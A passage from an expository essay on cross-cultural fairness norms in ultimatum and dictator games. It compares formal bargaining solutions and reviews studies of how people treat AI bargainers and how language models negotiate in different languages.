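The study may have missed a weak aversion to getting more in the other four societies, because only about 60 actors per society, spread over several years of age, were offered more than their partner. Blake and colleagues add that the aversion might appear in adolescence or adulthood, and that they did not test any foragers, herders or forest gardeners. They suggest that the Ugandan children may have picked up Western norms at their schools, which often hosted Western teachers and researchers, but they had no evidence that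 this caused the children's aversion.

Rejecting a division of one treat against four resembles refusing an ultimatum offer of 20 per cent, except that the other child didn't propose the division, so the refusal can't be a punishment for greed. Fehr and Schmidt's model can explain this refusal, because the actor's satisfaction is 1 − α(4 − 1), or 1 − 3α, which is below zero if α is more than a third. The model can't explain rejecting an advantage. With four treats against one, satisfaction is 4 − 3β, which is below zero only if β is more than 4/3, and Fehr and Schmidt assume β is below 1.

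As Blake and colleagues acknowledge, children who dislike getting less than a partner may not be concerned with fairness. They may not want a possible rival to get ahead. If so, children who grow up with more competition should start rejecting a disadvantage earlier. Less competition might explain the late start in Mexico, where the researchers worked in a small Maya community and most of the paired children knew each other.

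The children's results also differ from those of adults. American children rejected allocations that gave them more than their partners, but the Emory students accepted every hyper-fair offer. The students played anonymously, whereas the children faced their partners, so older American children may have rejected these allocations to appear fair. Blake and colleagues also consider concern for reputation a possible reason.

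### Does being watched make people more generous?

Being watched hardly mattered in an experiment with adults in 20 countries. *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt, not shame, motivates generosity* (Dolan, 2025) describes three versions of the dictator game run by Catherine Molho, a behavioural scientist at the Toulouse School of Economics, and her colleagues. In one, dividers knew exactly how their choice would affect the other person. In another, they could avoid finding out. In the third, they knew that other participants would see their decision under a pseudonym.

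On average, 60 per cent made the generous choice when they had full information, compared with 41 per cent when they could avoid it, a drop of nearly a third. The share fell in all 20 countries, although the countries differed in how generous people were overall. Making choices public raised generosity slightly in some countries and lowered it slightly in others, and the average effect was negligible. The effect was no stronger in countries whose culture emphasises shame.

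The study also found that people who scored higher on a test of proneness to guilt were more generous when they had full information and reacted more strongly to the chance to avoid that information, which fits the guilt explanation. In the ultimatum game, proposers can't avoid knowing what the responder will get, which favours generosity, so their offers may overstate how much people would share in daily life, where it is easier not to ask.

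The study partly answers the worry that dictators in different cultures give to look good. But Molho points out that the audience members were strangers, and people might care more about what colleagues or neighbours think. When Gurven and colleagues announced Tsimane dividers' names and gifts to their village, average giving rose by only four points.

### How people treat foreigners

People who share generously with a stranger from their own country may not treat a foreigner the same way. In the prisoner's dilemma, people tend to cooperate more with compatriots. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (2021) reports that this tendency varied very little between countries and persisted when people played in private. According to *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism* (2023), the tendency was significant in 39 of the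 42 countries.

The average hides considerable differences between people within countries. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* (2024) reanalysed the decisions of the 18,411 players. About 48 per cent cooperated more with compatriots than with foreigners and strangers, 32 per cent cooperated less with compatriots, and 20 per cent treated them alike. Some players probably fell into the first two groups by chance, but clearly not everyone favours their own country.

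Other experiments have found larger differences between countries. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (2025) reports that people in every country made more generous decisions towards members of their own group, though the size of the effect differed substantially. Overall, the odds of a generous decision were 4.57 times as high with their own group as with outsiders. If people were generous to outsiders half the time, they would be generous to their own group about 82 per cent of the time.

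The type of game may explain part of the disagreement. In a prisoner's dilemma, people may cooperate with compatriots because they expect cooperation in return. Someone who only divides money doesn't need to predict what the other person will do, so their choice measures concern for that person more directly. The 2021 paper lists differences in the game, the participants and the design as possible reasons why earlier studies in less industrialised societies had found more variation.

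How people treat a foreigner also depends on where the foreigner comes from. In *Similarity Predicts Cross-National Social Preferences*, Froehlich, Dorrough and colleagues studied 2,889 people in representative samples from ten nations. Participants cared more about outcomes for people from nations they rated as similar to their own, for example in how conservative or progressive people there are.

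Several of the same researchers published a larger study, *Cross-national social preferences across 25 nations*, in November 2025. According to the University of Cologne, its 6,182 participants were more generous to people from nations with a similar culture and similar national stereotypes. Clemens, Orifici and colleagues conclude that this pattern "goes beyond simple ingroup favoritism". So people do not treat all foreigners alike, and results for one pair of countries may not apply to another.

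In bargaining, favouring compatriots could cause refusals even if both countries had the same norm. For example, if people in both countries offer 45 at home and refuse anything below 40, proposers who give foreigners 8 less would offer them 37, and every foreign responder would refuse.

### When two norms meet

Different norms can have the same effect without any hostility to foreigners. Suppose people in country A think a responder should get 30 out of 100, people in country B think the right share is 50, and each group refuses anything lower. Within each country, every game ends in agreement. When proposers from A offer 30 to responders from B, the responders refuse and both sides get nothing. When proposers from B offer 50 to responders from A, the responders accept unless they distrust large gifts. If each side proposes half the time, half of the mixed games fail, although everyone has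 followed their own country's norm.

In the second round, for example, the Tsimane offered 27 per cent on average and would accept 7, while the Gusii offered 40 and demanded at least 38. If the two peoples played each other, a typical Tsimane offer would fall 11 points short of what a typical Gusii responder demanded, but a typical Gusii offer would easily satisfy a Tsimane responder.

A proposer who knows about the other norm can avoid the refusal. If q is the probability that the responder comes from B, a proposer from A who offers 30 earns 70 × (1 − q) on average, while an offer of 50 earns 50 for certain. The higher offer pays better once q is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent, so a selfish proposer from A will offer half even on a moderate suspicion that the responder is from B. Someone who sincerely thinks 30 is right may refuse to go higher, and a responder from B will then reject the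 offer even though both players understand the situation.

Responders might be more willing to accept a low offer if they knew it was a foreign custom and not an insult. This probably wouldn't work for everyone, since the children in Blake and colleagues' study rejected splits that gave them less than a partner who had no part in the decision.

Norms can also differ without causing refusals. When John Patton paired Achuar and Quichua players at random, the two peoples' offers differed, but responders from both accepted almost anything. Whether two norms clash therefore depends on what one side offers and what the other will refuse, so average offers alone aren't enough to predict it.

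Chuah, Hoffmann and colleagues (2005), in *An Economic Anatomy of Culture*, ran ultimatum games between people of different nationalities and knew of no earlier study that had done so. They recruited 366 Malaysian Chinese and British participants in Kuala Lumpur and at four British universities. Some sessions included only one nationality, while in others the experimenters told players that their partner came from the other group. Players divided 20 Malaysian ringgit or 10 pounds, and all sessions were in English.

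| | Malaysian Chinese | British |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer (%) | 46.3 | 44.2 |
| Proposers who offered exactly half (%) | 74 | 58 |
| Offers that responders refused (%) | 11.6 | 12.4 |

Malaysian offers were significantly higher on a test that compares the offers' ranks. But the averages differ by only 2 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The clearer difference is that more Malaysians offered exactly half. The two groups refused offers about equally often.

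These figures combine games played within and between nationalities, so they don't show whether refusals increased when the two groups played each other. Most proposers on both sides offered half, which also left little opportunity for conflict. Participants were mostly students or people with links to English-speaking institutions, and less educated Malaysians and Britons might differ more.

Chuah and colleagues also gave players a questionnaire of more than 200 items from the World Values Survey, to find out which attitudes explained the differences. The two groups differed on 11 of the 19 attitudes derived from the answers. Attitudes explained about 12 per cent of the variation in offers. Players who were more religious offered somewhat less, whereas Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues had tentatively linked world religions to higher offers.

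Eleven attitudes seemed to predict refusals, including support for gender equality, which was associated with more refusals. That result is fragile because the model used twelve predictors, including the size of the offer, to explain only about 22 refusals, so some of the predictors could have fitted by chance.

*Do cultures clash?* (Chuah, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2007), the published version of the research, reports that the two groups behaved differently both among themselves and when they played each other. It offers a clash of cultures as a possible explanation. A stronger test would pair two groups whose norms are known to differ widely and use the strategy method, with responders stating which offers they would accept from a compatriot and which from a foreigner. Researchers could then tell whether a refusal came from a different norm or from a harsher standard for foreigners.

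## Which rules of division do the results support?

Two peoples with different norms could both accept a rule only if it gave each side at least what it demands. The games in small-scale societies show which divisions people refuse, and a few other experiments test the formal rules that economists have proposed for dividing gains.

### Four rules

A bargaining solution picks one outcome from all those the parties could agree on. Suppose that A and B would get d_A and d_B without an agreement (their disagreement point) and u_A and u_B with one. Their gains from agreeing are

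g_A = u_A − d_A and g_B = u_B − d_B

The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known solution in 1950. It picks the outcome with the largest product of the two people's gains, g_A × g_B. The product is zero if either person gains nothing, so the rule never leaves one person without a gain when both could gain.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rival in 1975. Let G_A be the most that A could gain from any agreement that leaves B no worse off than without one, and let G_B be the same for B. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each person the same fraction of that maximum, so that

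g_A / g_B = G_A / G_B

The equal-gains solution, which theorists often call egalitarian, sets g_A = g_B. Under both rules, the parties take the largest feasible gains that satisfy the equation.

The greatest-total rule picks the outcome with the largest sum, u_A + u_B. As *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes, theorists don't usually count it as a bargaining solution, because it can leave someone worse off than they would be with no agreement.

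### Why the ultimatum game cannot tell them apart

Both players in the ultimatum game value every unit of money equally and get nothing without an agreement. If the responder gets s out of 100, the Nash product is s × (100 − s), which is largest when s is 50. Either player could in principle gain the whole 100, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also gives them equal amounts, as does the equal-gains rule. The greatest-total rule ranks all divisions equally, because each adds up to 100.

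An offer of half is therefore equally good evidence for all three bargaining solutions. It also fits a rule that none of them uses, rewarding people according to what they contributed. Debove, Baumard and André (2017), in *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, point out that the equal split considered fair in the ultimatum game is a special case of division by contribution. In their simulations, where agents choose whom to work with, an agent who produces twice as much as its partner ends up with two thirds of the product.

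Different disagreement points do little to separate the rules either. If A would get 40 without an agreement and B would get 20, the agreement creates a surplus of 40. All three solutions split this surplus equally, so A gets 60 and B gets 40. The rules lead to different divisions only if the players differ in how much they gain from what they are dividing.

### A case that separates them

Suppose A and B divide 100 units of a good. A gains 1 from each unit. B gains 2 from each unit but can use at most 60. If they don't agree, both get nothing.

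If A gets x units, A gains x and B gains 2 × (100 − x), as long as x is at least 40. The Nash product is 2x(100 − x), which is largest at x = 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes gains proportional to the most each side could gain, which is 100 for A and 120 for B, so x / (200 − 2x) = 100/120 and x = 62.5. The gains are equal when x = 200 − 2x, so x is 66.7. The total gain is 200 − x, which is largest at x = 40.

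| Rule | Units for A / B | A's gain | B's gain | Total gain | A's share of total gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total | 40 / 60 | 40 | 120 | 160 | 25 |
| Nash | 50 / 50 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 33 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 62.5 / 37.5 | 62.5 | 75 | 137.5 | 45 |
| Equal gains | 66.7 / 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 133.3 | 50 |

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions differ here because of the limit on what B can use. Without it, B could gain up to 200, and both rules would give each person 50 units. The limit excludes only divisions other than the Nash solution, so that solution does not change. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives B less, because the limit lowers the most B could gain.

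Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky also give the same division whatever scale we use to measure each person's gains, a property economists call scale invariance. If B gained 20 per unit instead of 2, neither rule would change how it divides the units. The other two rules lack this property because they add or equate the gains of different people, so they need some way to compare one person's gain with another's.

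Three of the rules lie on one scale. As Moore, Choi and Levine explain in *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), the economist Hervé Moulin describes a family of rules that differ only in how much they favour the person who gains less. If w is that weight, the rule picks the largest value of

(g_A^(1−w) + g_B^(1−w)) / (1 − w)

At w = 0 the rule maximises the total gain, and as w approaches 1 it becomes the Nash solution. At w = 2, A would get 58.6 units. As w grows without limit, the rule maximises the smaller gain, which in this case leads to equal gains. People who prefer different rules on this scale may therefore disagree only about how much equality matters. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is not on the scale, because it depends on what each person could have gained.

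Theorists are still proposing rules. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) argues that a relative utilitarian solution deserves a place in textbooks beside Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky. This solution measures each person's gain as a fraction of the most they could gain, then picks the division where the fractions add up to the most. In the example it gives B 60 units, as the greatest-total rule does, because that division has the highest sum, 40/100 + 120/120 = 1.4.

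### Offers that people make and offers that people accept

All three solutions recommend an equal split in the ultimatum game, so the game can't distinguish between them, but it can show whether people would accept half. Average offers, which ranged from 25 to 51 per cent in the second round, are a poor guide to this, because people in a society where offers are low may still be willing to accept half.

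Barr and colleagues matched every proposer's offer with every responder's list of acceptable offers in the same population and calculated what share of the pairs would end in a refusal. The table compares this with the share of responders who would refuse an offer of half.

| Population | Pairs that would fail with the actual offers (%) | Responders who would refuse half (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maragoli | 51 | 0 |
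| Sursurunga | 41 | 28 |
| Hadza | 35 | 16 |
| Gusii | 15 | 0 |
| Au | 15 | 0 |
| Emory students | 12 | 0 |
| Dolgan and Nganasan | 11 | 0 |
| The other eight populations | 0.3 to 8 | 0 |
| All populations | 14 | 3 |

In every population, at least 72 per cent of responders would accept an offer of half, and in 13 of the 15 populations all of them would. If every proposer had offered half, fewer games would have failed in every population.

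No offer much below half does as well. Among the Gusii, the lowest offer people would accept averaged 38 per cent, with a standard deviation of 6. Fewer than half of them can therefore have been willing to accept 30 per cent, though at least three quarters would have accepted 40.

The average minimum share that responders would accept was highest among the Gusii, at 38 per cent, and the average maximum was lowest among the Sursurunga, at 83 per cent. A share between 38 and 83 per cent would therefore be acceptable to the average responder in every population that answered both questions. But when one person gets 83 per cent, the other gets only 17, so for both shares to fall in this range, the division can be no more unequal than 62 to 38.

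This range is only a rough guide, because many individuals demand more than their group's average. It also leaves out what proposers would accept. Tsimane proposers offered 27 per cent on average, so they would lose about a quarter of the sum if they had to offer half, and the game did not test whether they would object.

The range means something different when the two people gain different amounts per unit. In the example with A and B, Nash gives each of them half the units, but A gets only a third of the total gain. Equal gains splits the gain evenly, but B gets only a third of the units. A typical Gusii responder would refuse B's share under equal gains if counting units, and A's share under Nash if counting gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky division comes closest to being acceptable either way, since B gets 37.5 per cent of the units and A gets 45 per cent of the gain. Nobody asked the Gusii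 about such a case, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that we need to know what people count before we can say which rule they would tolerate.

### People who refuse both low and high offers

Most populations that refuse both low and high offers strengthen the case for an equal split. They accept a narrower range of offers than other populations, but no responder among the Au, in Accra or among the Sanquianga refused half.

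The Sursurunga are the main exception. About eight of their 29 responders would refuse half, including the four who wanted "all or nothing", and a third of their proposers offered more than half. The Hadza are a smaller exception. About five of their 31 responders would refuse half, though none would refuse the whole sum.

Inequity aversion can't explain why some responders refuse half, because an equal split has no inequality. A higher offer might satisfy them, but no rule that treats two people alike can give both more than half. Two such responders dividing something between themselves would therefore reject any such rule. But they may only have been bargaining hard or, as Barr and colleagues suggest for a few players, using the game to send a message to others. If so, they might still accept an equal split outside the game.

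### Bargainers in Paris and Tokyo

Few researchers have tested these solutions directly in more than one country. *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) did so with 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo, almost all of them students. Each pair owned two imaginary chicken farms and had five minutes to agree on how to divide 150 hens between them. They could chat and make as many proposals as they liked. The hens laid eggs, which the experimenter bought for real money. If they did not agree, each player got a fixed number of hens. Players met a new partner in every round, and the farms changed between rounds.

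One of the twelve situations closely resembles the case of A and B. Each hen laid two eggs for the productive farmer and one for the ordinary farmer, and the productive farmer paid a 66 per cent tax on income above 150. Without an agreement, each farmer got 30 hens, which were worth 60 to the productive farmer and 30 to the ordinary one. The table shows how many pairs chose the exact division given by each rule. The equal-earnings rule gives both farmers the same final income, whatever the disagreement point.

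| Rule | Hens for ordinary / productive farm | Paris (43 agreements) | Tokyo (51 agreements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal earnings | 100 / 50 | 20 | 29 |
| Equal gains | 90 / 60 | 7 | 4 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 84 / 66 | 0 | 0 |
| Nash | 75 / 75 | 3 | 6 |

The division of 75 hens each also has the greatest total, so the rule of maximising the total did no better than Nash. In both cities, about half or more of the pairs chose equal earnings. Counting only exact matches is a little unfair to Kalai–Smorodinsky, because people are unlikely to settle on a number like 84. But most agreements were also closer to equal earnings or equal gains than to either scale-invariant solution.

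Across all twelve situations, equal earnings matched 45 per cent of agreements in Paris and 46 per cent in Tokyo. Nash matched 28 and 27 per cent, equal gains 23 and 24, and Kalai–Smorodinsky 12 and 13. Some rules recommend the same division in some situations, so one agreement can match several rules.

Agreements on equal earnings became less common as one side stood to lose more from them. In some situations, one farmer had a good income without an agreement and would have earned less under an equal split. When the loss was 17 per cent of that income, about a third of agreements still gave both farmers the same amount. When it was 44 per cent, about a fifth did, and when it was 62 per cent, none did.

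In both cities, the rule called deal-me-out came closest to the agreements on average. It gives both sides equal earnings unless one of them would do better without an agreement. In that case, that person gets exactly what they would have had, and the other gets the rest. Equal gains was second, and Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky came next, almost level with each other.

Navarro and Veszteg conclude that their findings hold in both cities. The ranking of the rules does, but the cities differed when the disagreement points were very unequal. In one such situation, the farmer with the better disagreement point got at least that much in 26 of 42 agreements in Tokyo but only 13 of 40 in Paris. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time, and a similar situation gave a similar result. Students in Paris seem to have been more willing to give up money for equality.

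### Does this rule out the Nash solution?

The experiment shows that pairs do not follow Nash's rule when gains are counted in money. But Nash meant his rule to apply to everything people care about, and people who dislike inequality care about more than their own money.

Suppose A and B, from the example above, both have the inequity aversion that Fehr and Schmidt describe, with α = 0.5 for earning less than the other person and β = 0 for earning more. If A gets x units and earns less than B, A's satisfaction is x − 0.5 × (200 − 3x), or 2.5x − 100, and B's is 200 − 2x. The product of the two rises until x reaches 66.7, where they earn the same. Beyond that point B earns less than A, and the product falls. So Nash's rule gives A 66.7 units and B 33.3, the same division as equal gains.

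An agreement on equal earnings is therefore compatible with the equal-gains solution, and also with the Nash solution between people who dislike inequality. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure each person's dislike of inequality separately and check whether it predicts what they agree to. Navarro and Veszteg mention a similar analysis as a possible next step.

### Experiments that favour other rules

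Experiments that did not compare countries support different rules. In *Experimental Comparative Study of Duopoly and Bilateral Monopoly*, a Polish study of negotiations between firms, Kalinowski (2009) found that players divided profits as the egalitarian solution predicts. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) cites an experiment by Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello as evidence that people prefer something closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

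In *Efficiency versus equality in bargaining*, Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018) found that many pairs passed over an equal division for an unequal one with a larger total, even when neither player could have got more than the equal division gave without the other getting less. More pairs did so when the unequal outcomes offered one player a larger income. The players could chat and make as many proposals as they liked, as in Paris and Tokyo, so this freedom does not explain why the results differ. Such results probably depend on which divisions the experimenter makes available and how much money players give up by dividing equally.

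People may also judge a division differently when they have no stake in it. Moore and colleagues asked online participants to choose the best compromise between three proposals from a local health department, which would affect three equally large groups. The researchers looked for cases in which the proposal with the greatest total differs from the one with the greatest Nash product. For example, one proposal might save two groups 101 dollars each per medical visit and the third group 1 dollar, while another saves every group 51 dollars. The first has the greater total (203 against 153), but the second has the greater product (132,651 against 10,201).

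Participants strongly preferred the proposals with the larger product. This is good evidence against the greatest-total rule among these participants, but weaker evidence for the Nash rule, because in cases like this one the Nash choice is also the equal one. The participants came from a single online pool, so we can't tell from this study whether people elsewhere would agree.

### What a test across countries would need

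The ultimatum game may also be a poor substitute for such a test. In *Putting negotiation in context*, Tosun, Navarro-Martinez and Yamamoto compared the United States and Japan and found that the game did not capture people's negotiating behaviour well across contexts or between the two countries, while simple questionnaire items did much better.

A better experiment would use situations in which the rules recommend clearly different divisions, as they do for A and B. Each person could divide tokens that are worth more to one player than to the other, up to a limit. Navarro and Veszteg got much the same results with tokens as with hens, so the method doesn't depend on the story about farms. Every rule's division should also come out in round numbers, so that people don't reject a rule merely because its numbers are awkward.

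The disagreement points would have to vary too. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, call it a recurring puzzle that people exploit a strong position less than theory predicts. The results from Paris and Tokyo suggest that the size of this effect could differ between societies. In some rounds the players should earn what they divide, because otherwise a rule that rewards contributions would look the same as equal division.

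Agreements alone would not show which other divisions people would have accepted. Before bargaining, each player should therefore say which divisions they would accept, as responders did in the second round. Researchers could then find the divisions that most people in each society accept and check whether any one rule always produces one of them.

The samples would have to be larger than in most earlier work. If half of the pairs in one society and 30 per cent in another chose equal gains, researchers would need about 90 pairs in each society to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With about 30 proposers per site, as in most of the second round, they could reliably detect only gaps of about 35 percentage points or more. They would also need several communities in each country, since neighbouring villages can differ.

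## What happens when AI takes part in the bargaining?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can make and refuse offers for their users. If people judge an AI's offer differently from a person's, or if a model bargains differently in different languages, results from games between people may not apply to bargaining that involves AI.

### What people think an AI should offer

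Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people to judge how others play. In September 2025, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated each of eleven ways to divide £10 in a dictator game. Some read that a person was dividing the money, and others that the person had delegated the decision to a language model. The four-point scale ran from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate", scored from −1 to 1. Participants could earn a bonus for matching the most common answer, so the ratings measure what people think others find acceptable.

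Both groups rated the equal split highest. But eight of the eleven divisions, from giving nothing to giving £7, scored lower when they came from a language model. The largest gap, for giving £4, was 0.21, nearly a third of the distance between neighbouring ratings. Even the equal split scored 0.20 lower, so part of the effect may be a dislike of letting a machine decide at all.

In October 2025, 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it is to refuse each offer in an ultimatum game. They thought a language model had as much right to refuse as a person did. They rated refusing an offer below half as no more appropriate when it came from a language model than when it came from a person, but refusing a hyper-fair offer (more than half) as more appropriate, by 0.12 for an offer of 60 per cent and 0.17 for the whole sum. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people object when a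 model gives away the money of the person it works for.

The two experiments are hard to compare because they differed in both country and game. They also measured opinions rather than choices, and the evidence on choices is mixed. Niszczota and Antoniou cite a 2025 experiment by Dvorak and colleagues in which responders demanded more from a language model than from a person. But in a 2003 experiment by Sanfey and colleagues, people reacted less strongly to low offers from a computer than from a person, perhaps because a simple program has no intentions to resent.

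### What it costs to be labelled an AI

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) tested how people treat a player they believe to be an AI. In groups of three, 2,234 people in the United States divided 12 points over ten rounds. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but every player was human, and nobody knew their own label. Any difference in earnings between the two labels therefore came from how others treated the label, not from how an AI bargains.

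In groups with both labels, "AI" players earned about 18 per cent less per round than "Human" players. They were in 84 per cent of the final agreements, compared with 88 per cent for "Human" players, but most of the earnings gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined. In their opening proposals, "Human" players who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.3 points to the "Human" and 2.4 to the "AI".

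Telling some groups that the AI was acting on behalf of a person hardly changed the gap, which was 16 pence per round when the AI was supposedly independent and 15 pence when it represented someone. The researchers could not quite rule out a small benefit from mentioning the person. So a person who sends an AI to bargain may get a worse deal just because it is labelled as an AI.

The penalty does not appear in every game. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), three people played a public goods game with a computer-controlled fourth player, labelled either human or AI. Cooperation depended on how the group behaved, not on the label. Players saw only anonymous feedback about the whole group, so they could not easily single out the AI. Communication also seems to help. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports that people who could chat before every round of a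 repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperated about 8 percentage points more with an AI than with another person.

### Japan and the United States

How people treat an AI also varies between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people recruited in Japan in the summer of 2021 with 604 people in the United States from an earlier experiment. Each person played one game, with either a human or an "AI agent".

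One game was a trust game and the other was a prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, the first player could stop, which gave both players 30 points, or trust the second player, who then chose between 70 points each and 100 for themselves and nothing for the first player. The table shows the percentage of people who cooperated.

| Decision | Japan, with a human | Japan, with an AI | United States, with a human | United States, with an AI |
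|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second player in the trust game | 66 | 56 | 75 | 34 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 41 | 42 | 49 | 36 |

Americans expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a person would, but many took advantage of it and felt less guilty about doing so. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 0.7 on average in the United States and 2.5 in Japan.

The evidence for a national difference is good in the trust game, but in the prisoner's dilemma the difference could be due to chance. The results do not show that people in Japan treat AI and humans alike. Japanese second players cooperated 10 points less with the AI, and Karpus and colleagues calculate that their study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed in Japan.

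The "AI agent" was also much simpler than a language model. It cooperated at random, at the same rate as people had in the same role, and its points went to nobody. The Japanese data predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and attitudes may have changed since. Neither game lets a player refuse a division, so the results do not show whether people in Japan would accept lower offers from an AI than Americans would. Niszczota and Antoniou, who studied only two rich Western countries, say researchers need to repeat their work elsewhere.

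### The same model in different languages

An AI that bargains for people in several countries will do so in several languages. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) and two Anthropic models (Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku) play each other in English, Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi. The models played 4,320 games, split equally among an ultimatum game, a sale and an exchange of resources. The table gives the results of the ultimatum game.

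| Language | Average first offer (%) | Offers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 43.3 | 93.1 |
| Hindi | 45.1 | 88.3 |
| Gujarati | 43.2 | 84.4 |
| Punjabi | 38.0 | 86.7 |

Comparing four languages gives six pairs on each measure, so Sinha and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, acceptance rates in Gujarati and Punjabi were still significantly lower than in English, but the rate in Hindi was not. A difference as large as the one between Hindi and English would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time before correction and just under 6 per cent after it.

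Offers in Punjabi were significantly lower than in each of the other three languages, and negotiations were longer in every Indian language than in English. Responders' earnings did not differ significantly between languages, and proposers' earnings differed only between Gujarati and Punjabi. In the sale, only the length of the negotiation differed significantly. In the exchange, models traded more in the Indian languages but ended up with about the same amounts.

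The Gujarati result is the most interesting because the first offers were almost the same as in English, yet the models refused more of them. The difference was therefore in what the responders would accept or in what happened after the first offer.

Some pairs in this game probably reached a deal after a refusal, which the standard ultimatum game does not allow. The two players' average earnings add up to 98 out of 100 in English and 94 in Gujarati. If every refusal had ended the game, they would add up to 93 and 84, to match the acceptance rates.

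Another weakness of the comparison with English is that researchers told the models to "speak and bargain only in" the Indian language, but gave no such instruction in the English games. The instruction might explain some of the gap, but not why Punjabi offers were lower than Hindi and Gujarati ones. The pattern was similar when the researchers reworded the instruction or wrote it in the Indian language.

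Newer models also bargain differently in different languages, but not in a consistent direction. Eom and Khandwekar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, had copies of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash haggle over twelve second-hand items and homes, in English and in Korean. They reached a deal in 77 per cent of the Korean negotiations and 52.5 per cent of the English ones, a gap that held after statistical correction. Buyers opened with nearly the same offers in both languages, but sellers then conceded much more in Korean. When the researchers told buyers to be cooperative, almost every negotiation in both languages ended in a deal. The gap came from negotiations in which buyers had no such instruction or were told to be headstrong.

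When the researchers repeated the test with Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Flash, the gap was only 14 points, and the true gap might be close to zero. They translated the instructions as well as the conversation, so a word such as "headstrong" may be stronger in one language than in the other.

*The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) compared English with Turkish in a game where each model played a different fictional actor. Mistral's model made concessions 5.5 per cent of the time in English and 19.5 per cent in Turkish, but with ten games in each language, the difference was not statistically significant after correction. The differences in concessions for Meta's Llama 4, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 and Qwen3.6 were not significant either. Some differences in tone remained significant, with Llama 4 using more coercive language in Turkish and Gemini 3.1 using less.

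So an AI could offer Punjabi speakers less than Hindi speakers even if both groups wanted the same thing. A model's lower offers in Punjabi reflect patterns in its training text, and Sinha and colleagues stress that such results are not evidence about how the speakers themselves bargain.

### Can a model stand in for a people?

Running games in remote villages is slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried using language models in place of the players. In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) built "synthetic cultural agents" for six peoples outside Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Five of the peoples (the Hadza, Machiguenga, Tsimane, Aché and Orma) had played the ultimatum game, but the sixth, the Yanomami of the Amazon, had not.

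For each group, a program searched Google for its characteristics, copied the text of the top results and picked out the most relevant passages. A more advanced model then wrote a cultural profile from these passages. The sources for the Hadza included Wikipedia, National Geographic and a blog post. GPT-3.5 Turbo received the profile and an instruction to answer as a typical member of the group. It then gave a yes-or-no answer to each possible offer, from 0 to 100 per cent, 100 times as proposer and 100 times as responder.

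The table compares the agents with the people who played in the first round of studies in small-scale societies.

| People | Offer the agents agreed to most often (%) | Most common human offer (%) | Times in 100 that agents refused an offer of 20% | Human refusals of offers of 20% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | 60 | 20, then 50 | 86 | 9 of 21 |
| Orma | 60 | 50 | 74 | no such offers |
| Aché | 60 | 40 | 71 | 0 of 2 |
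| Tsimane | 60 and 70 | 50, then 30 | 63 | 0 of 5 |
| Machiguenga | 60 | 15, then 25 | 58 | 1 of 10 |

González Bonorino and colleagues claim only a qualitative resemblance between their agents and real people, and even that is weak. The Hadza agents refused low offers most often, as the Hadza did, but all the agents refused offers far more often than real people. The Aché accepted every offer they received, while the Aché agents refused an equal split 39 times in 100.

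The agents did worse as proposers. Real Machiguenga made some of the lowest offers on record, yet the Machiguenga agents agreed to offer an equal split more often than any of the others. González Bonorino and colleagues describe these agents as more self-interested because they agreed to give nothing in the dictator game 20 times in 100, compared with 3 in 100 for the Aché agents. But in that game the agents turned down almost every division, including the equal one, so their answers are weak evidence of how much they would give.

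The study also reports that the Hadza agents refused significantly more low offers than the Tsimane and Machiguenga agents, but according to its appendix, only the difference from the Machiguenga is significant. One of the human benchmarks is also wrong. The study gives the Orma's average ultimatum offer as 31 per cent, which was their average offer in the dictator game, instead of 44 per cent.

Even a close match would be hard to interpret, because GPT-3.5 may have learned from text describing the first-round results, which have been in print since 2001. The web pages used for the profiles may also have mentioned these results. The study did not test for this. The agents did not reproduce the published offers, but the model could still have learned and repeated a general description, such as that the Machiguenga tolerate low offers.

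The Yanomami agents offered little and often refused offers, but there are no human results to compare them with. González Bonorino and colleagues propose a better test, in which researchers would build agents for a people who have never played the games, record the agents' answers, and then run the games in the field. The model could not have learned the results beforehand, because they would not yet exist.

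## Could people everywhere accept one rule for AI?

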